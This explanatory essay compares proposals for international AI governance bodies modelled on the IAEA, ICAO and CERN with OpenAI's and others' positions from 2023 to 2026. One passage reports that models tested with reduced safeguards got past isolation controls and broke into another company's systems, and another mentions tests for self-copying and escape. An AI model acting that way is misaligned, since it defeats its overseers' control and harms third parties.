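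Miles Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, nevertheless thinks an AI agency would be valuable. If every developer could see that the others were taking basic precautions, none would feel forced to abandon caution to keep up. He accepts that some states will still come into conflict, as Iran did, perhaps because its leaders decided that nuclear weapons would make them safer. That seems a fair reading of the nuclear record. Inspection can reassure states that want to cooperate, and it can give early warning about the others, but someone else has to act on the warning.

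### Chips in place of uranium

Most proposals for an "IAEA for AI" depend on finding something inspectors could count. Some, according to Lawfare, would monitor advanced chips the way the IAEA monitors uranium. Chips are the most promising option because they are physical objects that few companies can make, and training a leading model takes thousands of them. An agency could start with the manufacturers' sales records, much as nuclear inspectors start with a state's declaration.

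But the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling as developers find more efficient methods. The IAEA has not had to deal with a similar fall in the plutonium needed for a bomb. Suppose a treaty covers every training run above 1,000 units of compute, and the compute needed to build a system at that limit halves each year. After three years, a developer could build the same system with 125 units, well below the limit. The agency could lower the limit, but it would then have to inspect many more organisations.

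A trained model is also a file, and a thief can copy it without removing anything. If eight kilograms of plutonium leave a plant, its stock no longer matches its records, whereas copying a model leaves the original and every chip in place. Safeguards on chips could therefore help control who trains large models, but not who has them afterwards.

Like nuclear facilities, the largest data centres would be hard for a government to hide from satellites and foreign intelligence agencies, because they are huge and draw as much electricity as a town. But the same building can train a model one week and answer customers' questions the next, so its size shows how much computing could take place there, though not what kind.

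Inspectors also need to know what they are looking for. Even in the nuclear field, the line between peaceful and military use is less clear than it seems. Soviet diplomats argued in 1953 that nobody could separate producing nuclear energy from producing bomb material. India's delegate, Homi Bhabha, said in 1956 that any nuclear aid was potentially military aid, because it freed a country's own resources for weapons. Both arguments had merit, but inspectors can still check whether the declared plutonium is where it should be.

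A ban on training runs above a certain size would give AI inspectors a similar question, but the three problems Marcus and Reuel chose would not. When a chatbot favours men for a job, the fault lies in its peaceful use, and nobody has diverted it to a forbidden one. Knowing how many chips the developer owns would not help anyone find that fault.

The IAEA helps to enforce a ban that it did not create. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published to accompany the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out in its notes that nuclear law uses separate treaties, one of which set up the IAEA. The NPT, which contains the ban, came into force thirteen years after the agency's statute. An international agency for AI could likewise start before states agreed on any prohibition, but it would have little to inspect until they did.

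Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes both parts, with access to advanced chips as the incentive to join. Under his "Secure Chips Agreement", a state could import these chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of the most capable AI. An article in *Cosmos* magazine suggests a bargain closer to Eisenhower's, in which countries such as the United States and China would share some of their technology, and the agency would help enforce limits on weaponised or uncontainable AI.

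An offer of chips could be very persuasive to a country that has to import them. It would be less persuasive to China, which is developing its own, and would put no pressure on the United States. Countries that failed to win certification might also revive the complaint of neo-colonialism. Still, Belfield's proposal would give governments a concrete reason to accept oversight, whereas Marcus and Reuel offered only advice and tools.

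Private ownership is less of an obstacle than it appears. Companies run many of the world's nuclear reactors, and states bound by safeguards legally require them to admit inspectors. The IAEA's statute also forbids its staff to disclose "any industrial secret", so its drafters foresaw that inspectors would learn things owners wanted to protect. The United States could likewise require OpenAI to admit inspectors if it signed a suitable treaty.

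The larger difference is who runs the agency. States fund the IAEA in shares based on the UN's scale of contributions. The statute reserves seats on the Board for the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, and staff may not take instructions from anyone outside the agency. The Reason Foundation's *An international AI regulatory agency would threaten free speech, politicize AI* rightly objects that an organisation of governments is a poor model for a body that would also take guidance from technology companies.

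### What could an AI inspector measure?

An inspector at a data centre could count the chips, compare their serial numbers with sales records and check how much electricity the building uses. The inspector could then calculate the most computing the site could have done. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of a leading AI chip in 2023. Together they can perform 10^19 operations a second, or about 8.6 × 10^23 a day. If a treaty capped training runs at 10^26 operations, the site would need at least 116 days at full speed to exceed the cap. An inspector who came every three months and found no extra chips could rule out a violation at that site between two visits, though not a run that continued after the visit or was shared with other sites.

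For a site with 200,000 such chips, the same calculation gives less than six days. Quarterly visits would then be useless unless the inspector could also tell what the chips had been doing. Electricity use would give some indication, but a company can also keep its chips busy all day answering customers' requests. To be certain, the inspector would need the operator's records of each job, or chips that kept a log the operator could not alter. Such records could expose trade secrets and customers' data, and companies and governments would probably resist handing them over.

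Even a complete log of the computing would not show how the model behaved, including whether it gave biased answers or helped people make poisons. It also would not show what people did with the model after its release. Belfield's agreement avoids some of these difficulties by controlling chips at the border, where officials can see them, and leaving the supervision of models to national regulators. It would still need protection against smuggling, and it would do nothing about chips already in a country.

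Soon after OpenAI's chief executive and the UN secretary-general endorsed the nuclear comparison, Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) rejected it, arguing that the technologies are very different. CIRSD, a think tank in Belgrade, noted that several of the sceptics in the 2023 debate came from the nuclear field. The Reason Foundation added that AI changes rapidly and has countless users whose purposes nobody can predict, and asked who could sign an agreement on their behalf. States would sign it, just as states signed the NPT without needing signatures from the customers of nuclear power stations. The speed of change is a better objection, because it affects the thresholds and the tests as well as the treaty.

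Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, made a similar case in October 2026. He told Lenta.ru that verifying a comprehensive ban was "practically impossible" (*Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили*, 2026). He said that advanced work may be secret, and that AI spreads quickly, has both civilian and military uses, and can be built into many systems.

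Grossi also expressed doubts in July 2026, saying that he was not a great supporter of "what some call AI governance". He thought it almost impossible to grasp what was happening in Russia, China and the United States, and asked how anyone could lump it all together and pretend to manage it. RIA Novosti described him as opposing global control of AI in the headline of *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026).

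Grossi's published remarks were milder than the headline. He called for a practical approach based on some common criteria, and for work with the leading companies to obtain "certain minimum guarantees", as the IAEA works with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company. He did not mention an agency modelled on the IAEA, which he heads. A day later, RIA Novosti's *Гросси призвал при развитии ИИ оставить решения за человеком* (2026) reported his view that final decisions should remain with humans. Common criteria and cooperation with companies are fairly close to what Marcus and Reuel asked for in 2023. But Grossi knows better than almost anyone what inspection involves, so his scepticism about overseeing AI in three rival powers at once should be taken seriously.

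Supporters of inspection reply that an agency would not have to watch every user. Only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models, they do it in a few very large data centres, and most of their chips come from a handful of factories. By that measure, AI is easier to inspect than nuclear material, which the IAEA checks at over 1,300 locations. Mary Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) argue in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* that the world has governed global risks before, including nuclear weapons. But nuclear governance has been better at stopping the spread of the weapons than at restraining the states that already have them.

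The concentration argument answers the objection about millions of users well, as long as the purpose is to control the training of new models. It answers Kozyulin's point about secrecy less well, since a government that trains a model for its army may refuse to let inspectors in. It also applies only while training remains expensive. When a company publishes a model for anyone to download, people can run it on far fewer chips than it took to train, in places inspectors would not think to visit.

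## Would the aviation or physics model fit better?

ICAO, the second precedent in the Economist article, does not send inspectors into factories and cannot refer anyone to the Security Council. Marcus and Reuel called it a "softer kind of model", in which countries "make their own laws but take counsel from a global agency". That describes ICAO's own powers fairly, but other governments can close their airports to the airlines of a country that ignores the counsel, and much of the enforcement comes from this pressure. CERN, the physics laboratory Marcus repeatedly brought up in 2023, has no regulatory role.

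### How ICAO makes its rules

In 1944, 52 countries signed the Convention on International Civil Aviation in Chicago. It created ICAO, which now has 193 member states and a governing Council of 36 of them. The Chicago Convention leaves each country in charge of its own airspace, but Article 12 commits each one to keep its flight rules uniform with the international ones "to the greatest possible extent" and to prosecute people who break them. Over the high seas, where no country makes the law, the international rules apply directly.

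The detailed rules are either standards, which states regard as necessary for safe or regular flight, or recommended practices, which they regard as desirable. ICAO manages over 12,000 of them in 19 annexes to the convention, and a new one typically takes about two years from proposal to adoption. According to Poland's Civil Aviation Authority, most proposals go to the Air Navigation Commission, a body of technical experts, which may set up working groups. Member states and international organisations then review the draft, the commission examines it again, and the Council adopts it by a two-thirds vote. So 24 governments can adopt a standard for all 193, but it does not take effect if a majority of member states register disapproval.

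A state can still decline to follow a standard. Article 38 of the convention requires it to notify ICAO immediately of any difference between its own rules and the standard, according to ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices*, but this duty does not extend to recommended practices. When ICAO amends a standard, a state that will not change its rules to match has 60 days to give notice. For example, if a standard bars pilots over 65 from international airline flights, a country that lets its pilots fly until they are 68 can keep its law as long as it tells ICAO. Other countries then know about the difference and can refuse to let a 67-year-old captain fly into their airspace.

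ICAO calls putting its standards into practice "a sovereign regulatory responsibility" of states. Its profile of itself, reprinted in Impactpool's *ICAO*, includes the heading "Not a global regulator" and says that national rules always take precedence. ICAO cannot close a country's airspace or condemn an airline. Yet Albisinni (2022), in a legal study of the organisation, found its standards highly effective for rules that are not formally binding.

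### Why countries comply

ICAO audits countries rather than airlines. It reviews a country's aviation laws and how its regulator licenses pilots and certifies airlines, then publishes the country's level of compliance. Other governments decide how to respond. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, explain that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can bar a country's airlines from the United States if it judges that the country's oversight falls short of ICAO's standards. China and the European Union have related policies. The Chicago Convention allows this because it requires a state to recognise another's pilot licences and airworthiness certificates only if the other state's requirements meet the minimum standards.

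ICAO's auditors found serious weaknesses in how Thailand's regulator had certified the country's airlines, and in June 2015 ICAO publicly flagged a "significant safety concern". Japan and South Korea had already stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. In December the FAA lowered Thailand's rating, which prevented Thai airlines from starting new services to the United States. The European Union put no Thai airline on its blacklist that month, so the same audit had different consequences in different markets. Thailand set up a new regulator and made its airlines apply for their certificates again. ICAO withdrew its warning in 2017, but the FAA didn't restore the top rating until 2025.

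Market pressure is less effective against a country that has already lost access to the markets. After the West imposed sanctions in 2022, Russia added foreign-registered aircraft to its own register, although under Article 18 of the convention an aircraft cannot be validly registered in two states. ICAO's Council called on Russia to stop, asked the secretary general to report continuing violations to every member state, and referred the matter to the organisation's Assembly, according to AIN (2022). It could do little more, because Europe and North America had already closed their airspace to Russian airlines and the threat that worked on Thailand was no longer available.

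### Certifying countries for AI

In August 2023, four months after the Economist article, Reuel and eleven co-authors, led by the political scientist Robert Trager, published a plan for applying this system to AI through an International AI Organization, which would certify countries rather than companies or individual AI systems. It would agree on minimum standards for the most capable civilian AI and check whether each country's regulator enforced them. National regulators would deal with the companies, so a country with leading laboratories would not have to open them to foreign inspectors. A country without the staff to monitor its own companies could ask the organization to do it.

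The incentive to join is trade. Suppose Brazil and Canada are certified and a third country fails its audit. Brazil would ban imports of that country's AI and of products that depend on it, such as a hospital scanner that uses one of its models. Members that make advanced chips could stop selling them to the failed country. Canada would have to impose the same ban as Brazil, because enforcing the rules could itself be a condition of certification. Governments would normally prefer to leave enforcement to others, but one that quietly went on trading would put its own certificate at risk.

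This is much closer to a working design than anything in the Economist article. It is also more flexible than the identical national standards Marcus later wanted, because it sets only a minimum standard and lets countries add their own rules, as they already do on privacy. But Trager and colleagues focused on threats to public safety, where they expected agreement to be easiest, so a biased hiring chatbot would probably remain a national problem for some time.

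The plan depends on governments first agreeing what the minimum is, as Trager and colleagues say. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) gives some idea of their progress. Almost all of the twenty jurisdictions address the same four functions, in similar terms and with reference to the same few international documents, but they differ on nearly everything else. Of the 17 that define general-purpose AI, 15 use a written description or the kind of content a model produces to decide which models their rules cover. Only the European Union and South Korea use a property of the model itself, together with a numerical threshold. A quarter of the rules in the sample apply to a single sector, such as finance or the courts.

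These differences do not rule out certification, because an international organisation could write its own definition and ask everyone to adopt it. But they do mean that an auditor in 2026 would have no common rules to judge a country against, whereas ICAO's auditors have thousands.

Border officials would also have to recognise the forbidden product. They can identify an airliner by its registration number and meet it when it lands, but a chatbot arrives over the internet, and a model inside a scanner leaves no outward trace of where its developer trained it. The ban could be extremely broad if governments took it literally. It might cover shirts from a factory that used an uncertified model to plan its shifts, and it is hard to see how a customs officer would find out or why it would matter. Chips, the basis of Belfield's later proposal, would be easier to check at a border.

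A bigger difficulty is that the United States is the country most able to do without a certificate. The FAA can turn away a Thai airline with little inconvenience to Americans, who have plenty of others to fly with. If the United States stayed out of the AI organisation or failed its audit, the members would have to cut themselves off from ChatGPT and most of its leading competitors, which few would do. The United States, and probably China, would therefore have to join before the organisation could put much pressure on anyone else. Trager and colleagues suggest that a smaller group could start first and expand, but without the United States it would be enforcing rules mainly on countries that make little advanced AI.

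Speed matters too. Trager and colleagues describe their model as agile, but ICAO, the organisation they took it from, needs about two years for a typical standard. ChatGPT did not exist two years before the Economist article. An AI body could move faster if the treaty were general and experts could update the tests, as long as governments trusted those experts. Most of them work for a few companies. Trager and colleagues, two of whom worked at Microsoft, wanted the new body to draw on them in a structured way, much as ICAO's technical panels draw on the aviation industry. This is sensible, but it is also the kind of arrangement that made Marcus worry about regulatory capture.

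Trager and colleagues' plan covers only civilian AI. It exempts systems built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence and intelligence. They chose this scope because arms control is slow and private companies were doing most of the leading research in 2023. A government that disliked the standards could still move a project to its defence ministry, where audits of its civilian regulator would not cover it.

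### How CERN works

Twelve European countries established CERN in 1954. Hoos and Irgens, in *The European Commission is playing with words*, recall that Europe was losing its best scientists to the United States at the time, and that no European country alone could match either superpower. The founders pooled their money under a binding treaty. By mid-2025 CERN had 25 member states, a staff of about 2,700 and annual contributions of roughly 1.2 billion Swiss francs. Thousands of visiting scientists use its machines near Geneva and take what they learn back to their own universities.

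Each member state appoints one scientific and one political delegate to CERN's governing council. Hoos and Irgens, who help lead a confederation of European AI laboratories, stress that CERN takes only public money, which protects its decisions from private interests. Its treaty also forbids military work and requires it to publish its results or make them generally available.

CERN has no power over anyone else's research. It cannot inspect a laboratory in Illinois or set the safety rules for one in Japan.

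Physics suited this arrangement unusually well. No company wanted to build a 27-kilometre particle collider, so the member states had no industry to protect from it, and publishing the mass of the Higgs boson put nobody in danger. An international AI laboratory would compete with companies for the same engineers and chips. Trager and colleagues cite an estimate that American firms invested about $47 billion in AI in 2022, more than thirty times what member states contribute to CERN each year. Publishing openly would also be riskier, because anyone who obtained a capable model could remove its safeguards.

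### Three meanings of "CERN for AI"

People now use the phrase for at least three kinds of institution. One is a basic research laboratory, as in Marcus's 2017 proposal. It needs money, good scientists and a clear goal, but no authority over anyone.

By October 2023, Marcus also wanted a laboratory for safety research. It would need powerful models to study, and it could either train its own, at great expense, or ask companies for access, which they could refuse. *Building CERN for AI*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes something in between, a European laboratory that would build "AI systems people can trust" and also revive the continent's technology industry. Those goals may conflict when a safer model takes longer to build.

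The most radical version is a single international site for the most advanced AI. In October 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only institution allowed to develop such systems. Its member states would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. No government has created such a consortium. CERN is a weak comparison because it never had a monopoly and raced an American laboratory, Fermilab, to find the Higgs boson. A closer precedent is the Atomic Development Authority that American advisers proposed in 1946. Besides a laboratory, the consortium would need an inspectorate like the IAEA to find any secret competitors.

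### Europe's laboratories in 2026

The European plans belong mostly to the first group. Ursula von der Leyen promised a "CERN for AI" in July 2024, while seeking a second term as president of the European Commission. Science|Business' *EU's AI science plan gets mixed reception* describes the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE) as the Commission's way of keeping that promise. RAISE is a virtual institute that links existing European centres. It started in November 2025 with €107 million from the EU's research programme, a figure from CADE's *EU launches RAISE virtual institute to coordinate artificial-intelligence research*. In June 2026 it was still in its pilot phase and looking for scientists for its advisory board, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission seeks experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board* (2026).

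The Commission has also likened its planned AI gigafactories, which are very large computing centres, to a CERN for AI. It opened a call for seven of them in July 2026, as reported in Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026). Hoos and Irgens reject the comparison for both projects, and they are right that a set of computers or a bundle of research grants lacks the independence and common site that made CERN what it is. *The RAISE trilemma*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, suggests a compromise in which RAISE would keep its network but add a central hub for basic research.

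A stronger candidate appeared on 2 December 2026, when Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative with the Commission's support, as announced in Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026). It is to be a non-profit laboratory based on open science and should start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. Its founders describe its field as research that is too long-term for venture capital and needs too much computing power for universities, which is almost exactly the gap Marcus identified in 2017.

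The initiative starts with more than €1 billion. Private partners, including the chipmaker AMD and the German company Schwarz Digits, have committed €800 million of that over five years, or €160 million a year, about an eighth of what CERN receives. The participating countries also plan to provide 100 million hours a year on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. This is equivalent to about 11,400 GPUs running day and night. At 10^15 operations a second each, they could perform 10^26 operations in just over three months at full speed. This is enough for serious work on large models if the laboratory does not divide the time among too many projects.

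It still differs from CERN in important ways. Most of the initial money is private, whereas CERN's founders kept industry out, and its stated aims include European sovereignty and new start-ups. Seven neighbouring countries set it up to reduce their dependence on American and Chinese technology, whereas Marcus had in mind a neutral, worldwide institution. The initiative may well produce useful research on reliability, but the launch announcement gives it no role in checking anyone else's models.

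### Could one agency do all three jobs?

Each of the three existing bodies concentrates on a different part of the work Marcus and Reuel wanted from a single agency.

| Function | IAEA | ICAO | CERN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards | Publishes nuclear safety standards, which are largely advisory | Adopts aviation standards that states apply or report differences from | None for outsiders |
| Inspection | Checks nuclear material on site | Audits national regulators, which in turn inspect airlines | None |
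| Research | Runs some laboratories, partly to support inspection | Very little | Its main purpose |

The IAEA comes closest to combining the two models: its laboratories analyse samples that its inspectors collect. An AI agency could similarly build the auditing tools that its own reviewers and national regulators need. The Economist article described this kind of research, which would fit well in the same organisation as standards and audits of countries.

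A laboratory that trained its own advanced models would be much harder to include. It would compete with the companies whose regulators the agency was judging, and any country that failed an audit could accuse the agency of protecting its own product. The laboratory's scientists would want to publish, while the auditors would have to keep companies' secrets. The laboratory could also start with only seven member countries, but an AI safety standard has limited value if the United States and China ignore it. A CERN for AI would therefore do better under a separate treaty, which a few willing governments could sign without waiting for global agreement on rules.

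## How did it compare with what AI companies proposed?

On 16 May 2023, four weeks after the article appeared, OpenAI's Sam Altman unexpectedly endorsed a global agency while testifying to a Senate subcommittee alongside Marcus and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. But the agency that OpenAI described six days later would have ignored most of the problems Marcus and Reuel had written about, while holding far more power over the systems it covered.

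### The Senate hearing

In a June 2023 post, *Two models of AI oversight*, Marcus recalled that Altman had told him just before the hearing began that he supported the idea. Marcus replied, "terrific, you should tell the Senate", but did not expect him to do it.

When Senator Dick Durbin asked how an international body would get its authority, Marcus had no ready answer, and Altman asked to speak. "I want to echo support for what Mr. Marcus said", he began, according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). He thought the United States should act first but that effective rules had to be global. He admitted that this sounded naive, and cited the IAEA as a precedent. He also made a practical argument that Marcus had not, that the United States could set standards other countries would have to work with because few companies make the necessary chips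 and it has power over the AI companies. This answered Durbin's question better than Marcus had, though it relied on American power, while Marcus and Reuel wanted neutrality.

Later in the hearing Altman was less definite. Senator Lindsey Graham said a world organisation would never get this right unless it dealt with China. Altman replied that "it doesn't necessarily have to be a world organization", as long as some set of standards or controls had global effect. He seems to have cared more about global rules than about who would run them.

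Altman's plan for the United States was more detailed. A new agency would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. Before release, a model would have to pass specific tests, such as whether it could copy itself and escape onto the internet, and independent experts would check the results. Altman said it would be easiest to set the threshold for licensing by amount of compute, but he preferred to set it by what a model could do. He suggested one threshold for models that could influence people's beliefs or behaviour and another for models that could help create new biological agents.

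Altman also told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licences were not for "what these models are capable of today". That is hard to reconcile with his first threshold, the ability to influence beliefs. He had already told Senator Josh Hawley that these models' power to manipulate and persuade was among his greatest concerns, with an election due the next year. Marcus had submitted a study, not yet peer reviewed, in which opinionated language models changed their users' views. If that ability was enough to require a licence, GPT-4 might have needed one already.

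Montgomery wanted Congress to regulate uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest ones. Companies would have to tell people when they were dealing with a machine, and test high-risk systems for bias. When Graham asked whether the country needed a new agency, she said, "I don't think so", though she later agreed with Senator Cory Booker that she could imagine a need for a nimble monitoring agency. She would "potentially" accept licences, but only for some tools. The Decoder's *An unlikely alliance* overstates her position by reporting that all three witnesses advocated licences.

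IBM's approach deals quite well with the hiring chatbot that worried Marcus and Reuel. As Montgomery pointed out, an employer that discriminates because it relied too heavily on an AI tool is already responsible for the decision. But Hirono saw a problem with regulating by use, since the same chatbot can write a joke or help with election fraud. Its developer does not know in advance which a user will ask for. Rules for employers would protect some job candidates but would not require OpenAI to find out whether ChatGPT was biased.

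### OpenAI's agency for superintelligence

On 22 May, Altman and his OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever set out their own plan in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They used "superintelligence" to mean future systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work). They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations.

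OpenAI's "Governance of superintelligence" argued that the world would probably eventually need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence projects. Any project above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute, would come under an international authority. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test whether systems met safety standards, restrict how widely developers released them, and set security levels. Tracking compute and energy use would help it find the projects it needed to oversee. Companies could start by voluntarily adopting some of its likely requirements, and individual countries could then put them into law.

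The three founders also suggested that the leading developers coordinate. Governments could set up a joint project for them to join, or the developers could agree, with the new organisation's backing, to limit how fast AI capabilities grew each year.

The authority OpenAI proposed was much stronger on paper than the IAAI, which could compel nobody, but it was also much narrower. It was to focus on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) and leave questions such as "what an AI should be allowed to say" to individual countries. Models below the threshold would not need licences or audits. OpenAI put its own products in this group because it thought existing systems posed risks similar to those of other internet technologies.

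ChatGPT's false accusation against a law professor would therefore have been outside the authority's remit, both because the chatbot was below the threshold and because the complaint concerned something it had said. The authority would also have had no role in biased hiring advice or in AutoGPT, which ran on OpenAI's existing models and which Marcus told the senators "frightens me".

There is a reasonable case for some of these exclusions. Countries disagree about defamation and political speech, and a global inspector that had to settle those disputes might have no time for other work. OpenAI's plan also had the advantage of covering development as well as release, whereas Marcus wanted a safety review before a system reached 100 million people. A review before release would have come too late to prevent an incident in 2026. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes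 how, during the company's internal cybersecurity tests, models running with reduced safeguards got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

OpenAI's exclusion of all existing systems is harder to defend. In the same month, Altman told the Senate that independent audits of models were "very important" and supported labels showing the models' accuracy. OpenAI could have proposed light international duties for current products, such as publishing test results, and reserved inspections for the most powerful systems. Marcus and Reuel's proposal might also have benefited from some threshold, because an agency responsible for every chatbot in the world would have struggled to set priorities.

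### A panel without regulatory powers

At the Senate hearing, Senator Chris Coons had suggested another model, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a UN body that assesses climate science without telling governments what to do. In October 2023 a group with strong ties to the industry took up the idea. *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) called for a body of experts to assess what AI could do, how fast it was improving and what risks it posed. Mustafa Suleyman had co-founded DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory. His co-authors included Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic.

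The panel that Suleyman and colleagues proposed would deal only with safety and security, and would begin as "a purely fact-finding exercise". It would report regularly on the state of AI, estimate when the technology would reach various milestones, and help create internationally recognised benchmarks where none existed. They wanted it to have no regulatory authority so that governments and companies would trust it, and hoped it would lead to further cooperation. The UN has since set up a scientific panel with a similar task.

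The panel would have posed little threat to companies. It would respect their intellectual property so that they felt comfortable sharing detailed information, but it would have no right to demand any. Climate scientists can measure the atmosphere without an oil company's permission, whereas AI experts usually depend on a model's developer to learn what went into its training. Without access, the panel might have to base its assessments largely on what companies chose to disclose.

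Such a panel could still have done part of what Marcus and Reuel had in mind. For example, they wanted reliable figures on misinformation, and the panel could have agreed on how to measure it if its authors had been willing to count misinformation as a safety problem.

| | IAAI (April 2023) | OpenAI's authority (May 2023) | International panel (October 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Existing and future AI | Future systems above a capability or compute threshold | Current AI and where it is heading |
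| Harms covered | Bias, misinformation, misuse, unsafe agents and others | Mainly existential risk | Safety and security |
| Powers | Advice, research and tools | Inspections, audits, safety tests, limits on release | Assessments and benchmarks |
| Who governs | Governments, companies, universities and the public | An international authority with public oversight, design undecided | Independent experts from around the world, structure undecided |
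| Who pays | Governments, big business and society | Not stated | A stable, independent source, still to be found |

None of the three plans had a budget, and only OpenAI's included powers that would noticeably affect a company. Marcus and Reuel differed from OpenAI most in what they wanted an agency to work on. They were worried about products already on the market. In his opening statement to the Senate, Marcus asked for independent scientists to have access to new systems before wide release, so that they could help evaluate solutions as well as find faults. OpenAI accepted outside audits, but its May post gave independent scientists no part in running the authority. OpenAI wanted people around the world to decide democratically on the limits of AI systems, but admitted that it did not yet know how to arrange this.

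### Was regulatory capture a real danger?

Senator Peter Welch asked the three witnesses what could go wrong with a new regulator. Altman first answered that it might slow American companies and let China get ahead. Marcus said it might only appear to act, while its paperwork kept out small competitors. By June he was more worried, and in the post describing his conversation with Altman, he wrote that governments might make rules that protected the leading companies and did too little for everyone else. He'd had a "pit-of-my-stomach feeling" in May, when Vice President Kamala Harris met technology executives and there was barely any mention of scientists.

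People often suspect that large companies welcome regulation because they can afford it. If testing, audits and legal work for a licence cost $10 million per model, they would add 1% to the cost of a model that took $1 billion to develop, but double the cost of a $10 million one. Altman addressed this at the hearing, saying that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and that start-ups and open-source projects needed room to work. With a high enough licensing threshold, the developer of the $10 million model would pay nothing, and a newcomer would face the cost only when it got close to the leaders.

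But with the same threshold, OpenAI could support a powerful international authority in 2023 knowing that it would not regulate any product the company was then selling. Companies also stood to gain from having one set of rules instead of many, as Marcus had told the senators.

The hearing gave some idea of how capture can start without anyone intending it. After Altman listed the rules he would make, Senator John Kennedy asked whether he would be qualified to administer them. Altman said he loved his current job and offered to recommend people who could administer the rules. A government that lacks expertise may have to ask the industry for names. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, warned that the companies' scientists would "run circles around" any agency without money and experts of its own.

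Hawley thought agencies usually ended up controlled by the interests they regulated, and proposed letting people sue AI companies instead. Marcus objected that a lawsuit could take a decade or more, but did not want to rule litigation out. His June post called for approval before large releases, independent audits afterwards, labels on machine-made content, permission from copyright owners before companies used their work, and strong liability laws. This mixture is a sensible defence against regulatory capture, because a company that had won over the regulator could still be sued.

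OpenAI's lobbying in 2025 partly bears out Marcus's fear. In a March submission to the White House, OpenAI presented AI policy as a contest with a Chinese Communist Party "determined to become the global leader by 2030". It wanted freedom for developers in exchange for following "common-sense technical standards". Later that year, OpenAI wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, warning that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety, and asked that companies follow federal and global guidelines instead. Marcus and Reuel had also complained of a patchwork, but they wanted to replace it with more oversight. The United States then had no comprehensive federal law on AI safety, and there was no global regulator, so companies excused from state rules would have had few binding rules left to follow.

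Lobbying of this kind does not prove that Altman's testimony was a ploy. Marcus, who had sat about three feet from him, told the senators that Altman's sincerity about his fears was "very apparent physically", and in June he still thought Altman "at least in part sincere". Body language is weak evidence, but a person can fear superintelligence and still prefer light rules for the chatbot their company sells. Marcus's better point was that sincerity was not enough. He had heard that Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, could use all of OpenAI's models as it pleased, so it might be free to ignore Altman's good intentions.

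### What the companies said in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI became more willing to accept binding rules in 2026, though mostly at the national level. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published in September, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), called for mandatory safety rules for the few laboratories with the most capable models, including independent assessments and reports of serious incidents. He also endorsed four more California bills and acknowledged that OpenAI had not previously supported some of them. He attributed the change to the recent jump in capabilities.

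The word "U-turn" in Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026) fits the company's change since 2025 better than its longer record, because Altman had asked Congress for compulsory licences in 2023. The more important change was in which systems the rules would cover. In 2023 OpenAI wanted special controls only for future AI, but by 2026 it was asking for rules for models it was already building and selling. This is some evidence of Altman's sincerity and brings the company closer to Marcus. But Lehane still concentrated on the most advanced models, and the federal rules he proposed would probably not cover a biased hiring tool built on an older one.

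OpenAI later proposed a less powerful international body than it had in 2023. In May 2026 Lehane told reporters that the company would support a global body led by the United States, with China as a member, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). He compared it to the IAEA, but emphasised the nuclear agency's safety standards and broad membership. He said it could be created by linking the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) with the AI safety institutes that other countries were setting up.

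Altman developed the idea in the Financial Times on 1 July. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reported that his forum would set standards, provide impartial analysis of risks, and make the technology available to countries and companies that followed the rules. Access to AI would be a real incentive to join, as access to nuclear technology was under Eisenhower's plan. Supplying the technology would also give American companies a good deal of influence over the forum, which Altman wanted to act as "a governance mechanism over the labs".

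OpenAI gave the details on 21 September in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. The company wanted shared ways to measure how much AI research was being done by AI, decide when people must review that research, and classify and report incidents. The standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*), and each government would decide whether to adopt them. This was a large retreat from the 2023 authority, which could have restricted a model's release.

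It also brought OpenAI close to the "softer kind of model" in the Economist article, and OpenAI cited aviation, as Marcus and Reuel had. But voluntary AI standards would need some pressure to comply, as ICAO's have. Marcus and Reuel also wanted a neutral agency, whereas OpenAI wanted the work to run through CAISI and national industry bodies. OpenAI did ask that the standards favour no company or country, and that independent experts and academics have a say.

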